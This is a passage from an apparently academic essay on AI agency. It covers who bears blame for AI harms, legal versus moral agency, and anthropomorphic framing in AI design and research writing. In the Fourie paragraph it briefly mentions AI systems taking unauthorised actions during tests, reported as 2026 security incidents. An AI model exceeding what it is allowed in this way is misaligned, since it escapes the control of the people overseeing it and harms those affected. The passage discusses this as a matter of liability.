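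Companies have an incentive to shift blame onto their systems, which is a good reason to be suspicious when one says that its agent decided something. But calling a system an agent does not in itself excuse anyone. A dog can act, and its owner may still have to pay for the damage it does. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, even though the employee is clearly an agent. A company could also try to escape blame by denying that its system is an agent and calling the harm an unforeseeable malfunction. Since either description can serve as an excuse, it seems safer to settle who is responsible by asking who built the system, who put it to work and who could have prevented the harm.

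Fourie separates moral agency, which depends on inner motives, from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's actions. A corporation has legal agency, whatever we think about its moral agency. Fourie wants to leave room for AI systems to have legal agency without assuming that they are moral agents. He notes that when AI companies reported security incidents in 2026, nobody had ascribed the systems' unauthorised actions to the company or to the developers who set up the tests. Legal agency for AI might fill this gap, but it might also create what Timaite and Castelle fear, a legal culprit that owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone. Any law granting AI legal agency would have to keep a person or company liable for what the system does.

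### The agent as a design

The word "agent" may also affect what engineers build. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that the idea of an agent brings human assumptions into AI design. Engineers imagine a bounded individual with separate parts for perceiving and deciding, and describe it in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. The machine itself multiplies large arrays of numbers, and Gardner and Baulin say that describing it as having beliefs adds nothing to the mathematics. They want more research on intelligence that is spread across networks or arises from the physics of materials, without a central agent.

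Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. They took sentences about a "system", "network" or "model", removed that word, and had a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

A sentence scores above zero if "he" or "she" fits better than "it". Among nearly 159,000 papers, the share with at least one such sentence in the abstract rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

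These figures show how researchers write, which may not affect what they design, so Ibrahim and Cheng also give examples of designs. Engineers usually get a model to reason by having it write out its steps in words, as a person might on paper. Some have since let models reason in their internal numbers, without putting each step into words. Engineers also usually feed text to models in pieces that resemble words or parts of words. Models that take in raw bytes instead can avoid some of the problems that spelling mistakes cause. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that writing out the steps was also a human-inspired idea and worked very well, and they want researchers to use both human-inspired approaches and others.

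Gardner and Baulin are less convincing when they infer from the mathematics that goals are only an interpretation we add. The proteins in a bacterium have no goals, and we can still ask whether the bacterium has one. But their point about design does not depend on that inference. An engineer who pictures a human worker will tend to build one assistant with one memory and one job, and to organise a larger project like an office, with a researcher, a coder and a reviewer. That arrangement may work well, but copies of a program can also share a memory, split in two and merge their results, and an engineer thinking of an office would have no reason to try this.
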